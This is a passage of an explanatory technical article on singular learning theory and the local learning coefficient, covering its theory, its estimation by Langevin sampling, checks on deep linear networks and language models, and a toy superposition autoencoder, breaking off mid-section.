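# The local learning coefficient: a measuring instrument derived from singular learning theory

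## What singular learning theory says and what the coefficient measures

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began to develop in the late 1990s. It covers statistical models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, measures how much of the space around a good parameter setting is filled by settings that do almost as well. For two decades mathematicians mostly derived the coefficient by hand, one small model at a time. Since 2023 researchers have estimated a local version of it in large neural networks at successive points in training, and have interpreted changes in its value as signs of change inside the network. This work belongs to developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by tracking how it forms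 during training.

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of numbers, adds further numbers and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. These numbers are the network's weights. The loss measures how badly the network predicts its data. For a language model, it is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly finds the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves all the weights a small step that way. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual variety, computes each step from a small random batch of data, which makes the path noisy. The loss landscape is the surface formed by plotting the loss as a height above every possible setting of the weights, with one horizontal dimension for each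 weight. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, so a series of checkpoints records the network's path across the landscape.

Most language models are transformers. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes a transformer as alternating ordinary layers with attention layers, which mix information across the positions of a text. Each attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much information every position draws from each earlier one. Two heads in successive layers can form an induction circuit, which continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a text has contained the name "Marta Olsen" and has now reached "Marta" again. A previous-token head in the first layer has recorded at the position of "Olsen" that "Marta" came just before it. An induction head in the second layer finds that position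 and raises the probability of "Olsen" as the next token. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the coefficient while this circuit formed in a small transformer. The circuit is a good test of the coefficient because other researchers had already worked out what the two heads do without using the coefficient.

### Regular and singular models

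A statistical model assigns a probability distribution to each setting of its parameters. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different settings always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. The matrix measures how fast the distribution changes as the parameters move, and it is positive definite when a small move in any direction changes the distribution at a nonzero rate. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Fitting a straight line to points is a regular problem. Mixture models, hidden Markov models and neural networks are singular, and Watanabe remarks that models designed to extract hidden structure from data are naturally so.

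As data accumulate, the plausible parameters of a regular model concentrate in a bell-shaped cloud around one best setting. Much of textbook statistics relies on this fact, but it fails for neural networks. One reason is that different weights can compute the same function. For example, if a unit outputs zero for negative input and the input itself otherwise, doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it leaves the network's function unchanged.

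That symmetry holds throughout the landscape, and if it were the only one, a mathematician could factor it out and use the textbook theory. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and co-author of much of the work on the coefficient in neural networks, told Filan in *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* that the interesting degeneracy is the kind that differs from region to region. Degeneracy means that the weights can change in some directions with little or no effect on the loss. Its amount varies because different regions of the landscape contain qualitatively different ways of modelling the same data.

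A network with four weights illustrates the variety. Its output for an input x is a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), and the correct output is zero for every x. The network is correct if a and c are both zero, for any b and d. It is also correct if b and d are both zero, or if the two units cancel because b = d and a = −c. The perfect settings therefore form several surfaces that cross one another, and the loss landscape is not bowl-shaped at the crossing points.

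### The theorem and its dates

Bayesian statisticians compare models by the probability each assigns to the data, averaged over all its parameter settings. The negative logarithm of that probability is the model's free energy, and lower is better. For a regular model with d parameters and n data points, the free energy is approximately the lowest total loss the model can reach plus (d/2) log n, a formula Schwarz published in 1978. The second term penalizes complexity by adding half of log n for each parameter.

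Watanabe proved in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* (1999) that singular models obey a similar law with a different penalty, λ log n, where λ is a positive rational number no larger than d/2. For the four-weight network above, λ is 2/3, whereas a regular model of the same size would have a λ of 2. A companion paper, *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999), compared 2λ with the number of parameters. The two are equal in a regular model, but 2λ is smaller in a neural network, so it can be read as an effective number of parameters.

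*Algebraic Analysis for Nonidentifiable Learning Machines* (Watanabe, 2001) is the usual reference for the definition of the learning coefficient, λ. A book followed in 2009, and in 2010 Watanabe extended the result to models that cannot reproduce the source of the data exactly. Calculating λ from these results required knowing the distribution behind the data and doing difficult algebraic geometry. The 2012 paper removed both requirements by estimating λ from the data alone. The method still needed random samples from a distribution over all the parameters, which are difficult to get for a large network. Murfet recalls being "extremely pessimistic" that anyone would ever estimate the coefficient for a model with a hundred million weights.

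Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimated the coefficient with an approximate sampler that needs little compute, 24 years after the first theorem. By November 2026, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) had cited applications to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

### The coefficient as a rate of shrinking volume

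Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient through a volume. Take a setting w* at which the loss has a local minimum, and a small ball around it in which no other setting does better. The loss here is the population loss, an average over the whole distribution behind the data. Choose a permitted excess loss ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero this volume shrinks, and for small ε it follows the law

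V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient at w*, or "the coefficient" for short. The whole number m is the multiplicity. In simple cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out. A low coefficient means high degeneracy. The volume shrinks slowly, so many settings near w* remain almost as good as w* even under a strict tolerance.

With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. If the loss is instead w₁² + w₂⁴, the second weight can be as far as ε^(1/4) from zero, which is much further than √ε when ε is small. The area is then about 3.5 · ε^(3/4), so λ = 3/4. Dividing ε by 16 divides the disc's area by 16 but the second region's area by only 8, since 16^(3/4) = 8.

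*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives two rules for quickly computing the coefficient when the loss combines terms in separate weights. If the loss is the sum of the terms, their coefficients add, so w₁² + w₂⁴ has coefficient 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. If the loss is their product, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs.

| Loss near the minimum | Coefficient λ | Volume left after a 16-fold cut in ε |
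|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 1/16 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| w₁² alone, w₂ free | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| w₁² · w₂⁴ | 1/4 | about 1/2 |

The logarithm in the volume law appears when several weights share the smallest value. Levine uses the example of the loss a²b² on a square. This loss is zero along the two axes, and the region where it is below ε lies close to them. The area of that region is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

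The steepness of a quadratic valley does not affect the coefficient. If we make the first valley ten times narrower in one direction, so that the loss is 100w₁² + w₂², the disc becomes an ellipse of area πε/10. The constant c falls from π to π/10, but the exponent λ is still 1. In logarithms, log V(ε) = λ log ε + log c, and as ε goes to zero the first term grows in magnitude without limit while the second stays constant. In a regular model, the loss is a bowl in all d directions. Each direction contributes 1/2, however steep it is, so the coefficient is d/2 at every minimum, which is why regular statistics did not need a local version.

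The usual measures of how flat a minimum is rely on second derivatives, so they miss distinctions that the coefficient captures. At the minimum of w₁² + w₂⁴, the second derivative along w₂ is zero, as it would be if the loss did not depend on w₂ at all. The coefficient is 3/4 for w₁² + w₂⁴ and 1/2 for w₁² alone. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates, because such a change stretches volumes by a factor that stays between two fixed bounds, which alters only c. They also interpret λ, when m is 1, as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region each time an already small tolerance is halved.

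When a loss is neither a simple sum nor a simple product, mathematicians use resolution of singularities, a theorem Hironaka proved in 1964. It guarantees new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers. For the four-weight network, Watanabe found coordinates x, y, z and w in which the loss behaves like x²y⁶w² and the volume element like |x·y³·w|. Adding one to a coordinate's power in the volume element and dividing by its power in the loss gives 2/2 for x, 4/6 for y and 2/2 for w. The smallest of these, 2/3, is the coefficient at the origin. The coefficient varies among perfect settings. Where a and c are zero while b and d are non-zero and differ in size, the loss is quadratic in a and c and flat in the other two weights, so λ = 1. The single number in the 1999 theorem is the smallest of these local values.

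### Free energy and the switch between two regions

Volume matters in Bayesian learning because a region's posterior weight is an integral over all the parameter settings in it. Bayesian learning starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each setting is before any data arrive. Multiplying the prior by the probability that each setting gives to the data, then normalising, produces the posterior. Before normalisation, a region's posterior weight is the integral of exp(−n·Lₙ(w)) times the prior, where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of the setting w on the n data points. The region's free energy F is the negative logarithm of this integral, so the region with the lowest free energy has the most posterior weight.

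A rough calculation shows where the coefficient enters. Let L be the loss at the bottom of the region. Settings whose loss exceeds L by much more than 1/n contribute next to nothing, because the exponential makes them negligible. What remains is about exp(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), and V(1/n) is about c · n^(−λ). The negative logarithm gives

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

up to a constant and, where m exceeds 1, a term in log log n. The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards degeneracy. The first grows in proportion to the data and the second only with their logarithm, so the balance between them shifts as data accumulate.

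Suppose that region A has the higher loss and the lower coefficient, and region B the lower loss and the higher coefficient. Their free energies are equal when the advantage of B in accuracy has caught up with the advantage of A in degeneracy:

n · (L_A − L_B) = (λ_B − λ_A) · log n.

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a coefficient gap of 2, this becomes n / log n = 200, which gives n ≈ 1,457. At 1,000 data points the posterior still favours A by about 45 to 1. At 2,000 it favours B by about 120 to 1. The odds are the exponential of a difference in free energy, so a gradual increase in n moves the posterior abruptly from A to B. At the switch, the loss drops and the coefficient rises.

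The exact position of the switch depends on the terms left out. If the constants favour A by 3, the critical number moves from 1,457 to about 1,800. Murfet told Filan that nobody can control every lower-order term, so the formula alone does not guarantee that such switches occur in any particular model, even a toy one. The formula also requires the loss to be an analytic function of the weights, and w* to be at least as degenerate as any equally good setting in its neighbourhood. A third condition, relatively finite variance, limits how widely the log-likelihood ratio between the best settings and the others may vary from one data point to the next. This condition holds whenever the model can reproduce the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

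### From Bayesian learning to gradient descent

Watanabe's theorem describes how the posterior distribution over all weight settings changes as the number of data points grows. Large networks are instead trained by stochastic gradient descent, which produces a single setting that changes from step to step, and researchers plot the coefficient against the number of steps. Applying the picture of switches to training requires assuming that the network passes through regions of the landscape in roughly the order the posterior would. Murfet said this is "not a theoretically justified step", and Hoogland and colleagues call the connection an analogy. In September 2026 Levine still listed it as a central open question whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

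The supposition has some support from deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices. When trained from small initial weights, these networks first fit a low-rank approximation and then increase its rank one step at a time. Murfet sees this as the same progression from simple to complex solutions that one would expect from the free energy formula, though a rigorous account is incomplete even for these networks.

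Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studies an idealised form of training in which the weights move downhill under random noise of equal strength in all directions. Larsson starts the process at a setting of minimal loss and derives a candidate for its motion when the learning rate is very small. The candidate process moves towards settings with a lower coefficient and gets trapped there. This agrees with the free energy formula, which favours the lower coefficient when losses are equal, and it suggests one way the coefficient could fall during training. Larsson leaves open whether the process converges to the candidate. The result also concerns a fixed data set and a shrinking learning rate, whereas Watanabe's limit concerns a growing amount of data, and no one has rigorously connected the two limits.

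Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove a full theorem about the same kind of process. They calculate the average time it takes to cross a ridge between two separate sets of equally good settings. The height of the ridge determines the main, exponential part of this time. The time is also proportional to the temperature, which represents the strength of the noise, raised to a power that depends on the coefficient of the starting region. At a temperature of 0.01, with everything else equal, lowering the coefficient by 1 makes the wait a hundred times longer. Greater degeneracy therefore keeps a network in a region longer, at least in a periodic parameter space with a single ordinary pass over the ridge. The proof does not cover stochastic gradient descent, where the strength of the noise varies from place to place.

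In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) model the late phase of stochastic gradient descent as slow diffusion through a porous medium. They argue that it settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior that gives less weight to settings that are hard to reach. Their derivation assumes large batches and a coefficient that is roughly constant over the region in question. They note that the coefficient tends to be roughly constant away from phase transitions, which are the abrupt changes in training. Those changes matter most to anyone who wants to divide training into stages.

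The theory therefore gives researchers good reason to track the coefficient during training, but it doesn't guarantee what a change in the coefficient means. Researchers estimate it at many checkpoints, plot the curve, and treat a stretch between two plateaus as a stage. Experiments have to determine, case by case, whether these stages match the mechanisms that other methods have found inside the same networks. The long interval between theorem and measurement also raises the historical question of how far the theory determined what researchers built and looked for, and how far their measurements have since changed the theory.

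## How the coefficient is estimated and how the estimate has been checked

To follow the coefficient through training, researchers must estimate it at every checkpoint. Lau and colleagues do this by starting a random walk at the checkpoint and recording how much the loss rises along the way. If many nearby parameter settings are almost as good as the checkpoint, the walk stays among them and the loss rises little. Sampling random points around the checkpoint and counting those with low loss would not work, because in a space with millions of dimensions practically every point would miss the low-loss region.

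### From the volume law to an average loss

The walk draws samples from a localised posterior, a version of the posterior that concentrates around the checkpoint w*:

p(w) ∝ exp(−nβ·Lₙ(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖²).

The first term in the exponent favours settings with a low average loss Lₙ on the n data points. The inverse temperature β controls how strongly it does so: β = 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian weighting, and a smaller β tolerates more loss. The second term penalises the squared distance from the checkpoint, and γ is the strength of this localisation. It replaces the small ball in the definition of the coefficient, since a soft pull towards the centre is easier to compute with than a hard wall. The estimated coefficient is

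λ̂ = nβ · (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)),

where E is the average over the samples.

A short calculation shows how this average is related to volume. If we leave out the localisation term and assume that the volume of settings with excess loss below ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the volume of settings with excess loss close to ε is proportional to the derivative, and so to ε^(λ−1). The posterior weights each setting in proportion to exp(−nβε), so the excess loss follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the average excess loss by nβ therefore gives λ.

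The usual choice β = 1/log n comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*. With this choice, the estimator becomes unbiased as n grows, provided the prior covers only a bounded region. This result doesn't cover the Gaussian term that keeps samples near w*, because that term extends to infinity. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the term doesn't change the coefficient under suitable conditions on γ, which they leave for future work. Their expansion also contains a random error of order √(λ/(2 log n)), which shrinks very slowly as n grows. For a coefficient of 50 and a million data points, it is about 1.3.

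### The sampler and its settings

Drawing the samples is the expensive part. Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a method that Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. It starts at the checkpoint and repeatedly changes the weights by

Δw = −(s/2) · [nβ·∇L_B(w) + γ·(w − w*)] + √s · η.

Here s is the step size, ∇L_B(w) is the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data, and η is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The gradient points uphill, so the minus sign makes the first term in the bracket push the weights downhill. It also makes the second term pull them back towards the checkpoint, like a spring. The noise adds a random change to every weight. With very small steps and exact gradients, the walk would spend time in each region in proportion to that region's probability under the localised posterior. Each step takes about as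 much compute as a step of ordinary training.

The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the walk ends before it has spread out, and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, the walk overshoots, and the estimate comes out too high or becomes infinite. With the loss w⁴, for example, overshooting can grow out of control within a few steps. The gradient is 4w³, so when s·nβ = 0.1, the downhill term moves the weight by −0.2w³. This takes a weight at 3 to −2.4, which is closer to the minimum at 0, but it takes a weight at 4 to −8.8, then to 127, then to about −414,000.

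To detect numerical error, Lau and colleagues compute the acceptance probability from an older sampler, which rejects steps when this error is too large. They aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. If the average is lower, the step size should be reduced, although their paper mistakenly says the opposite. They also recommend running the walk until the loss stops rising and discarding the earlier samples. Even a slow upward drift in the loss can mean that the coefficient is seriously underestimated.

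The roles of β and γ are easiest to see in a single direction with quadratic loss (κ/2)(w − w*)², where κ is the curvature. Once the walk has settled, this direction contributes

½ · nβκ / (nβκ + γ)

to the estimate. The theory assigns it 1/2 however small κ is, as long as κ is positive. The estimator gives it close to 1/2 only if nβκ is much larger than γ. At κ = γ/(nβ) the direction counts for half of its proper value, and directions with much lower curvature hardly count at all. A strong pull therefore makes a network look more degenerate than it is. A larger nβ brings more of the weakly curved directions into the count, so the estimate changes with the temperature even though the coefficient in the theory has no temperature.

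Negative estimates are a third kind of failure, besides divergence and a walk that has not settled. The coefficient is positive by definition, but the estimate turns negative whenever the walk reaches settings with lower loss than the checkpoint. Shorter walks, smaller steps or a stronger pull make this rarer, but shorter walks and smaller steps risk exploring too little, and a strong pull can outweigh the loss. For troublesome cases, Lau and colleagues suggest a γ between 1 and 10.

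### How local the measurement is

In one test on a small language model, Lau and colleagues set β to 1/log 100, the value for 100 data points. If n is also 100, then nβ = 100/4.605 = 21.7, and an estimate of 50 means that the sampled weights have on average 50/21.7 = 2.3 nats more loss than the checkpoint. A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms. The typical probability the network gives to the correct next token has then fallen to a tenth of what it was. If the checkpoint had a loss of 3 nats, the samples would average 5.3, while guessing uniformly over this model's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens would give a loss of 8.5.

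The theory defines the coefficient locally, in the limit where the permitted excess loss goes to zero, but the estimate uses samples drawn at a finite temperature. The two can disagree even in one dimension. The loss 0.0001w² + w⁴ is quadratic very close to zero, so its coefficient is 1/2. At nβ = 21.7, the samples spread out to a distance of about 0.5, where the quadratic term is negligible, and the estimate is close to 1/4. Chen and Murfet showed in 2025 that the temperature works like a resolution setting on the loss landscape. On that reading, an estimate describes the shape of the landscape at one scale, so the scale should be reported with the estimate.

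The estimator's tests and uses have differed widely in scale. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. The table compares its settings with those of two tests by Lau and colleagues, one on the small language model and one on deep linear networks, whose coefficients are known exactly. The last column gives γ/(nβ), the curvature at which the estimator counts a direction at half its proper value.

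| Test | nβ | γ | Length of each walk | Curvature that counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, 100 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | about 72,400 | 1 | 50,000 steps | 0.000014 |
| Language model, 3.4 million weights (Lau and colleagues) | 21.7 | 100 | 200 draws | 4.6 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights (Urdshals and colleagues) | 30 | 300 | 100 steps | 10 |

The threshold is several hundred thousand times higher for the language models than for the deep linear networks. This ratio can't be converted directly into an error, because curvatures also differ between these kinds of model. Still, it means that accuracy in the first row is weak evidence for accuracy in the other two.

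### Deep linear networks, where the answer is known

A deep linear network only multiplies matrices, so a single matrix could compute the same function. Its loss landscape is still singular, because many sets of matrices have the same product. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of these networks at any depth and width, which made them the largest realistic models in which researchers can compare an estimate with an exact value.

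Lau and colleagues built 545 random networks in six size classes, from about a thousand weights to 100 million, with up to 40 hidden layers and widths of up to 3,000 in the largest. They gave each weight matrix an even chance of having its rank reduced at random, so that the degeneracy would vary. For each network they generated between 100,000 and a million artificial data points, started the walk at the weights that had produced the data, and averaged the last 10% of the steps. The estimates followed the theoretical values across all sizes, including when the walk started from weights found by gradient descent, which is closer to practice. Some walks diverged, and the team had to retune the step size for each size class.

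Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest coefficient among all the perfect settings of a network, while the estimator measures the coefficient at one of them. The first comparison therefore checked estimates against a lower bound on the correct value, as *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out. The paper's benchmark instead uses settings whose own coefficient is known. "Special" settings are the most degenerate ones, and Aoyagi's formula is exact for them. For "generic" settings, which are usually less degenerate, a result by Lehalleur and Rimányi gives the coefficient through a series of integer optimisation problems. These become infeasible to solve for large networks, so the generic tests stop at about 10,000 weights, while the special ones go up to 100 million.

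Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on 100 networks per class, with walks of 50,000 steps. Each sampler reached an average error near zero at some step size, but with plain Langevin dynamics a significant fraction of the walks diverged at those step sizes. A variant with RMSProp preconditioning performed best. It keeps a running average of the squared gradient for every weight and divides that weight's step size by the square root of the average, so that steeper directions get smaller steps. This variant stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes, with less scatter. It also ranked pairs of networks correctly more often, which matters most for comparing checkpoints. A related method based on Adam, a popular training algorithm, did about as well, but its accuracy declined gradually as the step size grew, while RMSProp broke down visibly enough for a user to notice.

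The accuracy of the estimates also varied with degeneracy. In the small networks, plain Langevin dynamics was accurate at generic settings but underestimated the coefficient at special ones. The RMSProp and Adam variants systematically overestimated it at generic settings, for reasons that Hitchcock and Hoogland cannot explain. Because degeneracy changes during training, an error that varies with it could exaggerate a real change or hide part of it.

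Passing every test on deep linear networks also doesn't show that a sampler works when the coefficient is lower than a count of dimensions suggests. In these networks, the coefficient always equals half the number of dimensions by which the set of perfect settings falls short of the whole space. In general, half that number is only an upper limit. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂⁴ is perfect at only one point of the plane, which falls short by two dimensions, so the limit is 1, but the coefficient is 3/4.

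The success is also hard to explain mathematically. Proofs that Langevin sampling converges usually assume that the gradient grows at most in proportion to the distance travelled. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this assumption when N is at least 2. Other theorems imply that the basic algorithm eventually diverges on such a loss, as the weight at 4 did on w⁴. In practice the walks give good estimates before that happens, and Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining what keeps them in a well-behaved region as a central open problem. In the largest networks of Lau and colleagues, the walk stays local mainly because it is short, rather than because γ pulls it back. Its 50,000 steps of size 2·10⁻⁸ move a weight by only about 0.03 along a flat direction, while the pull of γ alone would let the weight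 wander to a distance of about 1.

### Checks in networks without known coefficients

For ordinary networks, the estimate can only be checked indirectly. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection, varying one training setting at a time. Across five repetitions, the estimated coefficient fell and accuracy on new images rose with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, all of which are believed to push training towards simpler solutions. They also compared ordinary training on handwritten digits with entropy-SGD, an algorithm that directly seeks regions of low free energy. As expected, entropy-SGD ended at lower estimates. Both results are in the expected direction, but neither shows whether the estimates are too low by, say, a factor of ten.

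Two other tests concerned the sampling. In the first, on a network with two hidden layers of twenty units, the fast sampler's estimates agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses all the data and rejects faulty steps, for data sets of 100 to 100,000 points. In the second, Lau and colleagues rescaled two neighbouring layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, without changing the network's function. The estimate stayed the same, as the theory requires, but they had to adjust the step sizes by hand using the known scaling factor. In a real application nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, although preconditioners such as RMSProp are designed to learn it.

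Urdshals and colleagues used compression as a check that works on large language models. If a network sits in a broad low-loss region, rounding its weights coarsely should raise the loss only a little. They rounded every weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels, choosing the range of the levels to do the least damage. They then searched for the smallest number of levels at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5 nats. A network that needs many levels is hard to compress and should have a high coefficient.

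They did this for checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training. Within each model, the number of levels rose with the estimated coefficient, and a straight line fitted with an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fits exclude some checkpoints that did not lie on the line. The lines fitted less well with a cruder rounding method. When the team compressed the weight matrices by lowering their rank, the two quantities also mostly rose together, but in the largest model the relation levelled off late in training. Removing attention heads gave curves too rugged to compare with the coefficient.

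An R² of 0.98 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the coefficient and the number of levels both rise steadily during training, and steadily rising curves correlate strongly. Urdshals and colleagues note that a plot of the number of levels against the training step looks similar. A harder test would compare networks at the same step, for instance ones trained on different data, or check whether a network becomes easier to compress when its coefficient falls.

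The theoretical link between the two quantities is also loose. Urdshals and colleagues argue that rounding is harmless if one cell of the grid has no more volume than the low-loss region. For a network with d weights and a permitted excess loss ε, this gives

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε),

where the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels. With ε = 0.5 the logarithm is 1, so raising the coefficient by 100 in a network of 6.9 billion weights should add about 0.00000001 bits per weight. No experiment could detect that. The differences between checkpoints must have another source: either the estimates are far too small, or the constants that the formula leaves out change during training. The experiment supports the use of the estimate as a relative measure of complexity in these models, and it gives no support to the absolute values.

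Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates, which are in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of weights, are unrealistic. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 100 means that the samples average 3.3 nats more loss than the checkpoint, far above the 0.5 nats at which they measured compression. They also report that the estimates depend on β, and that the one value with a theoretical justification was too small for stable sampling in their setting. They therefore use the same settings at every checkpoint of a model and compare only those estimates with each other. This relies on the hypothesis that the unknown distortion stays the same throughout training. The hypothesis is harder to test thoroughly on larger models, since a single estimate for the 6.9-billion-weight model took about 3.5 hours on one high-end processor.

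### Checkpoints that are not minima

The definition of the coefficient requires a local minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not one. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out what the estimator returns in the simplest such case, a loss that is a tilted plane with gradient g. The walk slides downhill until the pull towards the checkpoint stops it. In the notation used above, the estimate is then

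−(nβ)² · ‖g‖² / γ.

The estimate is negative on a sloping plane, even though the plane has no curvature. With nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 1 lowers the estimate by 4.7. When a landscape has both slope and curvature, the slope lowers the estimate and the curvature raises it. As the gradient shrinks during training, the estimate can therefore rise even if the degeneracy of the landscape stays the same.

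Cai observed the effect in five small networks learning to classify handwritten digits. The usual estimate averaged −3,161 after the first pass through the data, turned positive between the eighth and ninth passes, and reached 253 after 40 passes and 373 after 100. The coefficient is never negative, so the early part of this curve can't be measuring it. The slope may still affect the estimate after the estimate turns positive, so a rise early in training needs more scrutiny than one near the end. A shrinking slope also changes the shape of such curves, which some researchers use to divide training into stages.

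Cai's own method drops the comparison with the checkpoint's loss. In the gamma distribution derived above, the variance of the excess loss is λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)² also gives λ. Imai proposed this approach in 2019 and proved that it converges to the right value under the theory's usual assumptions. Adding a constant to every loss does not change the variance, so the method does not require knowing the loss at the local minimum. However, researchers compute the loss on random batches, and the differences between batches add to the variance. In one of Cai's toy problems, whose coefficient is 1/2, this noise alone added 6.25 to the estimate, and the uncorrected method returned 6.83.

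Cai measures the loss several times at the same weights, on different batches, and uses the spread of the measurements to estimate the noise and subtract it. In the toy problem, the corrected estimate was 0.58, close to the value of 0.55 that Cai calculated for that step size. In the digit networks, the uncorrected estimate fell from 801 to 559 between passes 40 and 100, while the corrected one rose from 180 to 228. The two estimates moved in opposite directions in all five networks. At pass 40, batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected estimate.

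The correction does not solve the problem of slope. On a tilted plane, the variance method returns the usual estimate with its sign reversed, and the resulting positive number is easier to mistake for a real coefficient than a negative one. When Cai removed a linear component from the fluctuations of the loss, the late rise disappeared. Cai therefore presents the result as a diagnostic at a stated distance from the checkpoint, and calls it the local learning coefficient only where the theory's conditions hold.

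### Direct volume estimates and new exact values

In 2025 Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose published a rival method, which estimates the volume of the region around a trained network's weights where the network behaves similarly, within a fixed tolerance. A fast version often gives only a lower bound, because much of the volume lies along a few directions in which the region extends very far, and random sampling rarely finds them. They improve the bound by using gradient information to sample those directions more often. The result is a volume at one tolerance, so it includes the constant factor that the coefficient leaves out. If halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ, one could in principle recover the coefficient λ from the ratio of the two volumes. However, the logarithms of the volumes are very large in magnitude, so both would have to be estimated very accurately to get a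 reliable difference between them.

Exact values for more kinds of network would allow better calibration of all these methods. Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, derives upper bounds on the coefficient for networks with one hidden layer and describes them as a shopping problem. The number of weights into the surplus hidden units is the budget, the number of weights out of them is the number of items wanted, and the powers in the Taylor series of the nonlinear function are the prices. Those units contribute to the bound half the number of items that the budget buys, cheapest first and with fractions allowed.

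The rule reproduces the known coefficient for the four-weight network a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx) when the correct output is zero. Both hidden units are surplus, so the budget and the demand are both 2. The Taylor series of tanh contains the powers 1, 3, 5 and so on, and each power gives one item that uses that amount of the budget. The first item uses 1, and the remaining 1 covers a third of the second item, which makes 4/3 items in total. Half of that is 2/3, the value Watanabe found with resolution of singularities. For networks with a single input, the rule's upper bound agrees with the known coefficients. With more inputs the bound can be too high, so an estimate above it is certainly too large, but an estimate below it may still be wrong.

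Varadarajan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetries and Singularities*, come closer to a language model. They study the two matrices with which an attention head decides where to look, the query and key matrices, and keep the rest of the network fixed. The training data come from a "teacher" of the same form, so a perfect solution exists. The head's decisions depend only on the product of the two matrices. If each has d rows and k columns, one can therefore multiply the first by any invertible k × k matrix and compensate in the second, which makes k² directions flat. When the teacher's product has the full rank k and the data are rich enough to determine it, the coefficient is exactly

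λ = (2dk − k²)/2.

For a head with d = 256 and k = 32, dimensions typical of the small transformers in this field, the two matrices hold 16,384 weights and the formula gives a coefficient of 7,680. Estimates for entire Pythia models are in the hundreds. The comparison is rough, because the product in a trained head may have a lower rank, in which case the formula no longer applies. But a strong pull towards the checkpoint would also produce low estimates, because it suppresses every direction whose curvature is well below γ/(nβ). A test on such a head, with the β and γ that researchers use for language models, would show how much of the gap comes from these settings.

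## A toy autoencoder whose solutions are known in advance

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied a very small one to find out how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is one input number that stands for some property of the data. Features can share dimensions if few of them are active at once, though they then interfere with each other somewhat. Elhage's group called this superposition. The stored features formed pentagons, tetrahedra and other regular figures, and the group suspected that this was partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

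In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) mathematically derived many of the solutions of a toy autoencoder with six features and two hidden dimensions. This gave them exact coefficients to compare with the estimates, and a list of solution shapes to look for during training.

### Six arrows in a plane

The network computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Here x is the list of six features, W is a table of weights with two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. That makes 18 weights in all. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane, one per feature. In the data exactly one feature is active at a time, with a value μ between 0 and 1. If feature i is active, the output for feature j is

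ReLU(μ · (Wⱼ·Wᵢ) + bⱼ),

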